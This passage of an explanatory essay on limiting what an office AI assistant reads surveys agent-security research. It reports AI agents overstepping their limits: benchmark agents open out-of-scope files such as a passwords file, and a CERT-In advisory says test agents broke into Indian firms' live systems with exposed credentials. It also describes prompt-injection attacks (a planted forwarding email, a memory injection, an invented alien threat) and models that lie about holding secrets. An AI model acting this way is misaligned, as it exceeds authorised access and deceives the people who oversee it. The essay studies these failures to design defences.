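| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of workplace tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the system without policies on who may read what, so their results cover hijacked agents but not leaked secrets.

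A shared memory can connect compartments the firm meant to keep apart. Dongol models the attack that planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Each new conversation began with an empty context, but the software loaded the memory and treated it as trusted. Dongol proves that the defence works again if the software treats loading the memory as reading untrusted text.

The same rule makes sense for memories written by another agent, which Aegis already labels as untrusted. In Aegis, a memory's writer can lower its trust level but can't raise it above the writer's own. But Karunanidhi cites Louck's argument that an attacker can get round such labels if the agent summarises untrusted text and stores the summary as its own work.

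In a shared chat, every agent may read every message. Eisenach and colleagues' design would add the sender's label to each agent that receives a message. If the personnel agent has read a salary and writes "Thursday is fine", every agent that reads the message carries the label "confidential, HR", and the mail agent can no longer write to the recruiter. The firm could keep the personnel agent out of the chat, or let it reply only by choosing from options that the other agents have written.

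## Letting the agent judge what its task needs

Compartments work only if somebody has decided which files belong in each. The office assistant could instead ask for only what its current task needs. To book a meeting room, it needs the calendar and the list of rooms, and it has no reason to open anything else, secret or not. It can work this out from the manager's request before it reads any files, so the circular argument doesn't apply. But the assistant has to judge its needs correctly and keep to that judgement.

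### Minimum scope

The minimum scope of a task is the smallest set of sources and fields an agent needs to complete it. A field is one entry in a record, such as a home address. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of what agents read, also defines the scope by time period, file format and level of confidentiality. It includes an item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, which excludes items that would only confirm the answer or add background.

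Saltzer and Schroeder recommended something similar in 1975, writing that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. *SkillScope* (2026) applies this principle of least privilege to AI agents and points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Companies have usually set permissions by job role, because nobody could change an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the permissions from it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation makes the idea law for personal data. It calls the principle data minimisation and limits organisations to the data their purpose requires.

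Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) explains why the scope has to change with the task. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) lists what determines whether a flow is appropriate: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the setting, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as a promise of confidentiality. For example, the payroll officer may send the sales lead's salary to the pension provider, but the assistant may not post it in a group chat. Bagdasarian and colleagues generated labels for whether each of 26 facts about a person, such as age, medications and favourite food, was appropriate to share in various tasks. The labels for making a doctor's appointment and for getting film suggestions agreed on only 8 of the 26.

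Whether a task requires information is a separate question from whether the assistant is allowed to see it. The assistant is allowed to read the notes on every sales call, but it needs none of them to book a room. If the manager asks what the sales lead earns, the assistant needs the sales lead's salary, which the firm has forbidden it to see. A firm therefore needs rules that limit the assistant to what each task requires, as well as rules that forbid certain information. When a task requires forbidden information, the assistant has to leave the task unfinished.

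### Ten agents and no attacker

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, note that much of the research on agent leaks has looked at attacks, although harmless requests can also expose secrets. PrivacyPeek's 1,182 tasks are all harmless requests, and they cover sixteen areas of work, including healthcare, finance and law. The researchers wrote the templates and rules, and GPT-4o filled in the details and invented the records. Every agent had the same eight tools and at most six steps, and every task had at least one route that stayed within its minimum scope. Because nobody tried to trick the agents, any that went beyond that scope did so by their own choice.

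Each task tests one of seven ways of taking too much:

| What the agent takes | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated file with an ordinary name | 217 | It opens a staff list while checking a patient's glucose level |
| An unrelated file with a sensitive name | 158 | It opens "passwords_and_keys.json" during the same check |
| The right file in another format | 145 | It opens "loan_report.xlsx" when the user named "loan_report.docx" |
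| Data from the wrong period | 138 | It loads a patient's full history when the user wants today's readings |
| Extra fields | 218 | It fetches a whole patient record to report two laboratory values |
| A file with a confidentiality warning | 163 | It opens a judge's private notes while reviewing a case file |
| Evidence for a sensitive conclusion | 143 | It reads a customer's purchases, which suggest a pregnancy, to report a loyalty balance |

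The main measure is the content exposure rate, the share of tasks in which a tool returned something from the researchers' list of out-of-scope items. An agent that refused every request would score a perfect 0%, so the researchers also calculated the rate for only the completed tasks. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Exposure, all tasks | Exposure, completed tasks | Secret revealed when asked |
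|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.48 | 6.77 | 7.61 | 16.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.76 | 15.99 | 17.21 | 28.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.61 | 29.44 | 30.50 | 46.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.32 | 10.58 | 13.29 | 19.37 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.53 | 18.36 | 19.36 | 29.61 |
| Qwen3 30B | 79.95 | 21.07 | 23.07 | 33.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.76 | 27.75 | 30.81 | 37.48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70 | 20.56 | 22.51 | 25.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46 | 51.95 | 53.91 | 57.53 |
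| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03 | 48.22 | 48.73 | 51.86 |

Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more information they didn't need, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The rates barely change when only completed tasks are counted, so failed tasks explain little of this. GPT-5.1 was an exception. It had the second-highest completion rate but read less unneeded information than five of the other agents, so a capable agent doesn't have to read as much as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

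The last column comes from a separate test. After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked it a direct question about the secret, such as whether any loan applicant had an unclear immigration status. Another model judged whether the answer revealed the secret. In 13% of tasks on average, the agent revealed a secret even though its tools had returned nothing on the list. It may have inferred the secret from permitted data or correctly guessed "yes". The exposure rate is therefore a better measure of what an agent read.

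Checking only the agents' finished work would have missed most cases in which they read out-of-scope data. In about two thirds of the tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4 read such data, its answer to the user didn't reveal any. In one task, where it had to email a colleague a project update, it also opened a file called "private_server_information_and_passwords.json". It kept the contents out of its answer, but repeated an administrator's password when the researchers asked about the file.

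The percentages depend heavily on how Zhang and colleagues built the tasks, and they are weak evidence of how often a real office assistant reads too much. The minimum scope is so strict that an agent exceeds it by opening the spreadsheet behind a written report to check a figure, as a careful employee might. Real tasks also don't always have a narrow route that an agent can recognise in advance.

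### Telling the agent to take less

The obvious remedy is to instruct the agent not to expose private data. Zhang and colleagues told five of the agents that they were privacy-aware assistants, listed protected categories such as health and financial records, and prohibited them from exposing such data without authorisation. Exposure fell from 20.56% to 11.77% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.22% to 36.47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than half of the original exposure remained for all five agents.

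With Llama 3.3 70B, a reminder to think about whether the material was private cut exposure from 29.44% to 22.93%, and the full instruction cut it further, to 16.75%. Some of the improvement may come from refusals, because the full instruction also told agents to refuse certain requests about named people, and the rates include tasks the agents didn't finish. The instruction was also mostly about revealing data, not reading it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) uses a more specific instruction that tells an agent to prefer the tools with the fewest permissions and, if a tool fails, to try others at the same level before moving up.

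Confidentiality markings inside the data were less dependable. In 44 tasks, the secret text itself included a warning such as "CONFIDENTIAL", named the role allowed to see it and prohibited sharing it. When asked for the secret, five agents revealed it more often in these tasks than in the other 1,138 (by 4 to 11 percentage points), three revealed it less often (by 6 to 8 points), and two showed little difference. With only 44 marked tasks, each one shifts the rate by 2.3 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase of nearly 10 points amounts to about four tasks. The two groups also contained different tasks. The paper's conclusion states that the markings worsen leakage, but its appendix correctly says that the comparison can't show this.

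Instructions have also had a mixed effect on what agents send. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three older models twenty everyday requests, such as checking the weather near the user's cancer hospital. The weather service needs only the city, but an agent may send it the hospital's name and full address. Between 81% and 88% of tool calls included unnecessary private data, and explicit instructions to send less cut this to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model. Google (2026) advises developers to put personal information in a tool call only when the tool can't work without it. Li and Xu's software enforces a similar rule by rewriting the call, for instance replacing the hospital's address with "New York, NY". This keeps the address from the weather service, but the agent has already read it.

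The newest agents in the PrivacyPeek tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. *FORTIS* (2026) covers the newer GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it tests whether they choose skills and tools with more permissions than they need, not which data they read. The benchmark *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) did examine reading, and all seven models it tested retrieved significantly more than the request authorised. Having the agent audit its own choices helped, mostly through an explicit filtering step, but it cut the excess by only 43%.

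### Confidential records in India

Agents have also gone beyond their tasks outside the laboratory. A 15 October 2026 entry in *Advisories*, published by India's national computer security agency, CERT-In, describes agents that AI companies were testing on the open internet. The agents reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in with passwords and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, some in public code repositories, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. Reading the records went beyond the tasks the AI companies had authorised.

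None of the affected organisations noticed the incidents, which the AI companies found in internal reviews and reported voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), this was India's first official account of such behaviour, and CERT-In named no firms. The reports can't be used to estimate how often agents do this, because they include only cases that a developer detected and chose to disclose. They do show that a limit is weak when it exists only in the agent's instructions, because the exposed passwords worked whatever the task was. In some cases, agents found and used the same password in separate operations.

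### Setting the scope before the agent reads

A more secure design takes the decision away from the agent. A separate component that never receives text from strangers determines the scope from the request and other trusted information, and ordinary software enforces it.

AirGapAgent was an early version of this approach, for an agent that answers outsiders' questions on a user's behalf. Bagdasarian and colleagues first tested an ordinary agent that had the user's whole profile and decided for itself what to reveal. An outsider could defeat it by making up a new situation, for example by claiming that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent told them everything. An agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data without such a message, but only 45% after a single one.

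AirGapAgent adds a second model, the minimiser, which runs before the conversation starts. If t is the user's task, U is the user's data and d is a general privacy preference, the minimiser M selects a smaller set of data:

U_min = M_d(t, U)

The agent that talks to the outsider receives only U_min, so even the most persuasive story can't get anything else out of it. Under the same attack, this agent protected 97% of the private data. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for something more, as a doctor might, the agent has to refer the question to the user.

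The minimiser first decides from the field names which fields suit the task, then receives the data and copies out the approved fields. Only the copying requires the actual values. For a record with named fields, ordinary software could do this step, so no model would read the forbidden fields. The design also assumes that everything in U is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a profile of 26 facts but not for the manager's mailbox, where strangers write much of the text.

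Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, extended the idea from facts to actions. Their system, Conseca, gives a language model the request and some trusted context, such as the user's name, known email addresses and the names of files and folders. The model writes a policy that lists the permitted tool calls and any conditions on them, and explains the reasons in plain English. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. One request was to fetch unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The resulting policy let the agent send email only from the user, Alice, to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It didn't let the agent delete anything.

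On twenty invented tasks, an agent without a policy completed 14.0 on average and one with Conseca completed 12.0. An agent with a fixed policy that banned only deletion completed 12.2, and one with a policy that banned every change completed none. The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems to a colleague's address. The agent without a policy obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This evidence is encouraging but thin, and it concerns sending mail rather than reading it. The same kind of policy could restrict reading, since reading a file is also a tool call.

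Conseca depends on its trusted context being trustworthy. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to contain an injected instruction. A file name can too, and their prototype trusts file names. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that a hijacked agent could predict the policy and reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless. Conseca checks each action without regard to earlier ones, and its designers list rules for whole sequences as future work.

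Google has adapted the approach for Chrome, whose agent can browse websites on a user's behalf. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a gate that decides which sites are relevant to the task without seeing any web content. It keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If a page contains an advertisement from a site on neither list, the browser hides it from the model. The agent can propose a new site but can't add it without the gate's approval.

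That was the design, but the first version tracked only the second list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) later examined several browsers with agents. They got the agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to steal data from one site for another, and found that the preconditions for the attack also existed in Chrome with Gemini if an injected instruction succeeded. The gate also applies to whole sites, so a task that needs one email puts the entire webmail site on the list, including every other message in the mailbox.

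### From a request to a list of fields

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes finer limits, which cover the details of each tool call and the fields that its result may contain. Suppose the manager asks the office assistant to "email our Leeds customers whose contracts end next month and offer them a meeting". A component that sets the scope could work as follows:

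1. It receives the request, today's date, and the names of the firm's databases and their fields, but none of the values.
2. It chooses the customer database as the only source.
3. It asks of each field whether the task would fail without it.
4. It writes a rule that lets the assistant read the necessary fields for Leeds customers whose contracts end next month, and send mail only to those customers' addresses.
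5. Ordinary software enforces the rule and refuses a request for whole records.

| Field | Would the task fail without it? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact's name and email address | Yes | Yes |
| City | Yes | Yes |
| Contract end date | Yes | Yes |
| Contract price | No | No |
| Payment history | No | No |
| Bank details | No | No |
| Notes on sales calls | Probably not | Unclear |

The software also has to apply the firm's ordinary permission filters, so that the scope can narrow the assistant's access but never widen it. By this point, nobody has read a customer's record or had to decide whether any particular record was secret.

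The call notes show the limits of the method. The assistant can write a good email without them, so the strict test excludes them. But a note might record that a customer has asked the firm to stop writing. The notes belong in the scope if emailing that customer would count as doing the task incorrectly, and the manager's request doesn't settle whether it would. The notes are also free text, so the field's name gives little idea of what they contain. A salesperson may have typed a customer's bank details there.

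### Requests that are too vague

Some requests don't make clear what information the task needs. If the manager writes "Get me ready for Thursday's meeting with Priya", the assistant might need Priya's sales figures, her sick leave or her salary. The calendar entry might say "pay review", which would settle the question, but then what the assistant may see depends on the data it reads. Anyone who can send the manager an invitation could write "pay review" in it and so get the salary into the assistant's context. Tsai and Bagdasarian give a harder case, in which the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests. Conseca's policy writer can't predict which actions to allow without seeing the email, but Conseca withholds the email from it for safety.

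The assistant could start with a narrow scope and give the manager a thin briefing, or it could ask what the meeting is about. A quarantined model could also read the invitation and choose from a fixed list of meeting types, though a false invitation could still make it choose "pay review". Asking is safest, but it takes the manager's time. The problem matters because vague requests are common in offices, and in the *OverAct* tests the specificity of the request was the strongest predictor of how far agents exceeded their authority.

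Even a precise request may not have a single minimum scope. To find out whether the manager is free on Thursday, the assistant could read the calendar or search the mailbox for invitations, and neither source contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. It found more than one smallest set of permissions for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of tasks in Google's services. In such cases somebody has to decide which kind of access the firm minds least, because ranking permissions by risk doesn't reliably settle the choice. Microsoft's own scale, for example, gives the same level to a permission that opens 355 operations and one that opens 11.

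### The workflow's owner

Zhang, Han and colleagues say that the person responsible for the workflow, rather than the agent, should set the agent's scope, together with a data steward, a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field. These people can list the permitted sources, give the agent a view of the database that leaves out certain fields, and have unclear cases sent to a person. The head of sales could decide once, for all renewal emails, that the assistant may see a "do not contact" box but not the call notes.

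Setting the scope of each task by hand takes a lot of work. If a firm has 150 recurring tasks, and agreeing and testing the scope of each takes two hours, the lists take 300 hours, or about eight weeks for one full-time employee. The firm also has to revise them whenever a database or a task changes. One-off requests, which are much of what people want an assistant for, would have no list. Tsai and Bagdasarian built Conseca partly because people can't write rules for every situation in advance. They expect developers to combine generated policies with rules that experts write by hand. In the office, the owner could set the outer limit for each type of work, and a model could narrow it for each request.

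The owner's lists will probably err toward including too many fields. If a list leaves out a field that the task needs, the assistant fails and somebody complains, but an extra field doesn't stop the work, so nobody has a reason to look at the list again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A firm that wants to limit access to what each task needs would also have to check its logs for fields that the assistant keeps reading but never uses.

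## What a refusal reveals

Even with a well-chosen scope, an assistant will sometimes ask for information it isn't allowed to see. If a screener reads a file before refusing access to it, the refusal is a clue to what the file contains. Suppose a salesperson asks the assistant every month whether the firm is planning redundancies. In January and February the screener finds nothing sensitive, and the assistant replies that it found no such plans. In March the assistant replies that it can't help with that question. The salesperson can infer from the change that the firm is probably planning redundancies, without having seen the plan.

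### Verdicts that depend on the secret

If a screener would withhold a file for some possible contents and allow it for others, anyone who sees a refusal can rule out all the contents the screener would have allowed. What the assistant sees then depends on the secret contents, which violates noninterference. A refusal reveals nothing about the contents only if the screener would have refused whatever the file contained.

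The size of the leak depends on how many harmless files the screener also refuses. Suppose a share p of the files are secret, and the screener withholds all of those plus a share r of the ordinary ones. Then the chance that a withheld file is secret is:

P(secret | withheld) = p / (p + (1 − p)r)

A more accurate screener reveals more through its refusals. In the folder of 1,000 files with 20 secrets, p is 0.02. A perfect screener has r = 0, so every file it withholds is certain to be secret. If the screener also withholds a random 20% of the ordinary files, the chance that a withheld file is secret falls to about 9%.

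Developers can easily introduce this kind of leak by accident. *Liquid Information Flow Control* (2016) describes one in EDAS, a website for managing conference papers. An author could see that two of their papers were still awaiting a decision, but the page also had a column for each paper's conference session, which the software filled in only for accepted papers. The author could tell early which paper had been accepted and which had been rejected. A filter looking for the word "accepted" would have missed the leak, because the word didn't appear beside either paper.

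Filters on AI models have the same weakness. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. If such a filter blocks a passage, the passage was almost certainly in the training data. The paper uses this to work out the cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Other filters compare requests from many users to detect attacks, and their refusals can reveal what another user has asked.

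A language model that has to guard a secret itself can even reveal the secret in its refusal. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which a model already had a protected value in its context and received a request designed to extract it. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 trials, and 27 of those answers quoted it while refusing the request. A fixed refusal message would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't hide which requests the model refuses. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) told three models not to confirm or deny guesses about a code. One model refused 40% of the requests that contained part of the code and another refused 50%, but neither refused any of the requests that didn't.

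### Refusing questions about totals

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI assistants existed. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the total pay of a team, while keeping each person's figure secret. A program called an auditor compares each new question with the answers already given, and refuses if the new answer would let the asker work out somebody's figure. This method is unsafe if the auditor uses the true answer to decide whether to refuse.

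Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture notes, gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Suppose the three numbers are bonuses, in thousands. The asker requests the total, and the auditor answers 15. The asker then requests the highest of the three, and the auditor refuses. There are three cases to consider:

- The highest can't be less than 5, because three numbers below 5 can't add up to 15.
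- If the highest were more than 5, the auditor could safely have given it. With a highest bonus of 7, for instance, the other two would add up to 8 in some unknown way, and the asker wouldn't know who had the 7.
- If the highest is exactly 5, all three bonuses must be 5, and the answer would reveal them all.

Only the last case explains the refusal, so the asker now knows all three bonuses.

Questions about maxima alone have the same problem. Suppose the auditor has said that the highest of five bonuses, x₁ to x₅, is 10, and the asker now requests the highest of x₁ to x₄. If one of those four is 10, the answer is 10 again and doesn't identify anybody. Otherwise the answer is below 10, which would show that x₅ is 10. An auditor that refuses only when an answer would reveal someone's bonus will refuse only in the second case, so its refusal also reveals that x₅ is 10.

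The trick also works on a large scale. In a company with 1,000 employees, an attacker could form 200 groups of five and ask both questions about each. If no two bonuses are equal, the fifth person has the highest in about one group in five, so the refusals would reveal the exact bonuses of about 40 people. Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, notes that earlier researchers had overlooked the problem, and that some of the auditors they proposed would let an attacker learn the data of a large fraction of the people in a database.

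A refusal can also disclose values when combined with a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, the secret values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop anyone from learning one to within a point. The asker requests d₁ + d₂, and the auditor refuses. It would refuse only if the total were low enough or high enough to reveal both values that precisely, so d₁ and d₂ are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The asker then requests d₂ + d₃, and the auditor answers 50. Now d₂ can't be near 100, so d₁ and d₂ are both between 0 and 1, and d₃ is between 49 and 50.

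The auditor made a mistake on the second question because it considered its past answers but not its past refusal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) proposes an auditor that works out everything each refusal disclosed and uses it to judge later questions. Such an auditor would infer that d₂ was near one end of the scale and detect that giving d₂ + d₃ was dangerous. But tracking past refusals wouldn't have protected the three bonuses, because a single refusal disclosed them all.

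### Deciding without looking at the data

A more thorough solution is to decide whether to answer without looking at the secret data. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013; the journal version of a 2005 paper) calls this simulatable auditing. The auditor may use only the past questions, the answers it gave and the new question. It refuses if the new answer would be a breach for at least one data set that fits the past answers, even if it would not be a breach for the real data. It looks up the true answer only after deciding to give it.

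The asker has all the information the auditor has, so the asker could run the same program and predict every refusal. The refusals therefore reveal nothing new about the data.

The drawback is that the auditor refuses many harmless questions. This table shows how the two kinds of auditor would respond to a request for the highest bonus, once the asker knows that the total is 15:

| Actual bonuses | Auditor that looks at the data | Simulatable auditor |
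|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | refuses | refuses |
| 4, 5, 6 | answers 6 | refuses |
| 2, 6, 7 | answers 7 | refuses |
| 1, 2, 12 | answers 12 | refuses |

The true answer would have been safe in every row but the top one. The simulatable auditor still has to refuse in all of them, because if it refused only in the top row, its refusal would reveal that the top row applied. For the same reason, once it has given the highest of five bonuses, it will always refuse to give the highest of any four of them.

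Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that an auditor can handle questions about maxima this way if a breach means someone learning a person's exact value. Totals are harder when the values have known limits. If scores run from 0 to 100, any two people might both have scored 0, and a total of 0 would reveal both scores. An auditor that refused whenever a breach was possible would have to refuse every total.

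For totals, the researchers therefore used a definition based on probability. The answers must not greatly change an outsider's estimate of the chance that a person's value lies in a particular small range. The researchers proved that simulatable auditing of totals is possible under this definition. Without looking at the real data, the auditor generates many random sets of data that fit the past answers, and refuses if the new answer would be a breach in too many of them. When the auditor does allow an answer, there is still a small risk that it is a breach for the real data.

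Cutting every link between the data and the decision is safe but stricter than necessary. The auditor could announce in advance that it will refuse to give the highest bonus whenever that bonus is below 8. If it then refuses, the asker learns that three bonuses adding up to 15 are all below 8, which fits 5, 5, 5 but also 4, 5, 6 and many other combinations. The asker doesn't learn anyone's exact bonus, and the auditor can still answer when the highest bonus is 12.

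### Finding a salary in ten searches

An AI screener that reads files before ruling on them is like the auditor that looks at the data. Suppose the office assistant can search staff records by job title and pay, and the screener withholds every record that contains a salary. The assistant gets "1 result withheld" if a search matches a record and "no results" if nothing matches. The firm sets salaries in whole hundreds from 20,000 to 122,300, so there are 1,024 possible salaries.

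Somebody who wants to know what the sales lead earns can use these replies for the same halving search that the erased copy's yes-or-no answers allowed:

| Search: sales lead earning at least | Reply | Salaries still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 71,200 | withheld | 512 |
| 96,800 | no results | 256 |
| 84,000 | withheld | 128 |
| 90,400 | withheld | 64 |
| 93,600 | no results | 32 |
| 92,000 | withheld | 16 |
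| 92,800 | no results | 8 |
| 92,400 | no results | 4 |
| 92,200 | no results | 2 |
| 92,100 | no results | 1 |

The only possible salary left is 92,000. Ten searches are enough because each reply carries one bit, and ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. The screener made no mistakes, since it withheld the record every time a search matched it. The firm could give the message "1 result withheld" the same label as the record, but the message would then restrict what the assistant could write next, just as reading the record would.

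**Limiting the number of searches** helps less than one might expect. After five searches, the asker knows that the salary is between 90,400 and 93,500. A limit of three would leave 128 possible salaries across a range of nearly 13,000. The limit also has to apply to each record rather than each user, or two colleagues could split the searches. An agent doing honest work may easily need more than three searches involving the same customer or employee, so a limit low enough to protect the salary would block many ordinary tasks.

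Giving the same reply for "absent" and "forbidden" defeats this search, because the asker gets "no results" ten times. Security Boulevard (2022) describes a similar effect in Precursor, a device for storing passwords and messages, whose designers wanted to make it hard to prove even that secret files exist. An attacker who has no evidence of hidden data can't easily demand it.

In an office, replying "no results" both when a file is hidden and when it doesn't exist misleads honest users. A manager who gets that reply when searching for legal advice on a contract may sign the contract. "Nothing available to you" is better because it is true in both cases. The firm also has to remove every other difference between the cases, such as a longer delay or a link among the sources like the one that exposed the "Project Bunny" email in the Copilot test. If the assistant tries to save a new file under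 a hidden file's name, an error message will show that the name is taken. Giving the same reply in both cases also hides nothing from someone who already knows that the file exists, perhaps from an email.

**Noise** makes each reply less informative. If the screener gave the wrong reply at random a quarter of the time, each reply would carry at most about 0.19 bits, and the asker would need at least about 53 searches instead of ten. But honest users would also get wrong replies to about a quarter of their searches, which no office would accept.

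Noise suits statistics better. Differential privacy, the best-known method, adds random amounts to answers so that one person's record makes little difference to what anybody sees. With a fairly strict setting (ε = 0.1), a count of people is typically off by about 14. That hardly matters in a count of 5,000 employees, but it makes a count of a 30-person department useless. Each answer also uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and when it runs out, the system has to stop answering.

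**Refusing by topic** means that the screener turns down every question about an individual's pay, whatever the answer would be. This decision is simulatable because it depends only on the question, so the asker learns nothing about salaries from the refusals, even after a thousand searches. A language model can also make the decision safely if it sees only the question. It may misjudge some questions, but its mistakes can't depend on salaries it has never read. The drawback is that the assistant can't tell employees their own pay, or give a recruiter the salary in the firm's own job advertisement, unless somebody writes exceptions that also ignore the secret data.

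This is probably the best choice for salaries, since few tasks need one person's pay. It works less well for whole files, because a screener often can't tell a file's topic without reading it. If files are labeled in advance, the screener doesn't have to read them, but changing a label later can itself be a signal, as Sandhu pointed out.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Governments have a standard way of refusing by topic. When somebody asks for information whose existence may be secret, officials reply that they can neither confirm nor deny having it. In the United States this is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

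The reply protects a secret only if officials also give it when there is nothing to hide. Suppose 1,000 people ask the police whether they are under investigation, and 10 of them are. All 10 get the reply "neither confirm nor deny". The formula for withheld files shows how much they learn from it, with p = 0.01 and r as the share of the other 990 people who get the same reply:

| Share of the other 990 who get the same reply | Chance that a person who gets it is under investigation |
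|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| All | 1% |

Suppose 1,000 people ask the police whether they are under investigation, and 10 of them are. If the police tell the other 990 that they aren't, refusing to answer the 10 reveals that they are. If everyone gets the same reply, each person's chance of being under investigation stays at 1%, as it was before anyone asked.

The 990 are worse off, because they could have had a reassuring and truthful "no". A kind official will be tempted to make exceptions for worried people, and each exception makes a refusal more revealing for everyone else. Witnesses are in a similar position. Shmatikov's notes quote Oliver North, who cited his constitutional rights when he declined to answer questions about US arms deals with Iran. If a witness does this only when the true answer would be damaging, the audience can infer roughly what the answer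 is.

AI models don't follow any such policy by default. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which eight models each held a secret number and received direct requests for it. They refused all 160 requests, but some denied having a secret, while others admitted to having confidential instructions. Users can infer from the admission that there is something to find. The denial is a lie, and once users know that an assistant lies about this, they can't trust its honest denials either.

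The assistant that is asked about redundancies every month should therefore give the same answer every month, such as "I can't discuss staffing plans". The firm has to adopt this policy while it has no redundancies planned, and keep to it even in years when a plain "no" would reassure staff. If it adopts the policy only once it is planning redundancies, the change in the assistant's answer will reveal them.

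### Harmless answers that combine

A screener can also disclose a secret without refusing anything, if the answers it allows fit together. Suppose it will say how many people in a group are on the redundancy list, but never who they are. It gives three answers about four employees:

- Of Ann, Ben and Cara, one is on the list.
- Of Ben and Dev, one is on the list.
- Of Ann and Dev, one is on the list.

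If Dev weren't on the list, Ann and Ben would both have to be, which contradicts the first answer. So Dev is on it, Ann and Ben aren't, and the other person must be Cara. Shmatikov uses the same equations to show that the danger depends on which values are possible. If the three totals were sums of money instead of counts of people, many different amounts would fit, and nobody could work out an individual figure.

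People can sometimes work out a hidden value by combining the visible data with general knowledge about it. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university database that hides Bobby's hourly pay. If everyone knows that the university pays all its faculty the same rate, and the database shows that Carrie, who is also on the faculty, earns $200 an hour, then Bobby does too. Danny, who is on the support staff, has also hidden his pay. Under a rule that support staff in California can't earn more per hour than faculty, he can earn at most $200 an hour. If the database also showed that Danny works 30 hours for a total of $2,100, anyone could calculate that he earns $70 an hour.

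The researchers tested how bad this can get using invented tax records with 14 fields and ten rules of this kind. Under one rule, if two people live in the same state, the one with the lower salary has the lower tax rate. The researchers blanked out the state in some records and gave the data to HoloClean, a program that repairs errors in databases. HoloClean restored every missing state correctly.

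Their remedy is a standard called full deniability. Let V be what the asker can see, V₀ a version of the database in which everything is blank, and I(c | V) the set of values that a hidden entry c could have, given V and the rules. The standard requires, for every hidden entry:

I(c | V) = I(c | V₀)

So it counts as a leak if the asker can rule out even one value. Earlier methods protected only exact values, and would have let the asker learn the $200 limit on Danny's pay.

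To meet the standard, the software looks for combinations of visible entries that narrow down a hidden one, and hides at least one entry from each combination. For Bobby, it could hide Carrie's pay or the fact that she is on the faculty. But the asker might be able to work out the newly hidden entry from others, so the software treats it as a secret too and repeats the search until it finds no more leaks.

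This worked well on the tax records. With the extra entries hidden, HoloClean restored at most 15% of the secret ones, and a cruder method that guessed according to how common each state was restored between 3% and 10%. Choosing the extra entries at random from the same combinations, instead of selecting them carefully, meant hiding 5.3 times as many. Relaxing the standard reduced the number of hidden entries only slightly. The software hid almost as many when the asker was allowed to rule out half of the possible values, and about 15% fewer when the asker was allowed to rule out nine tenths.

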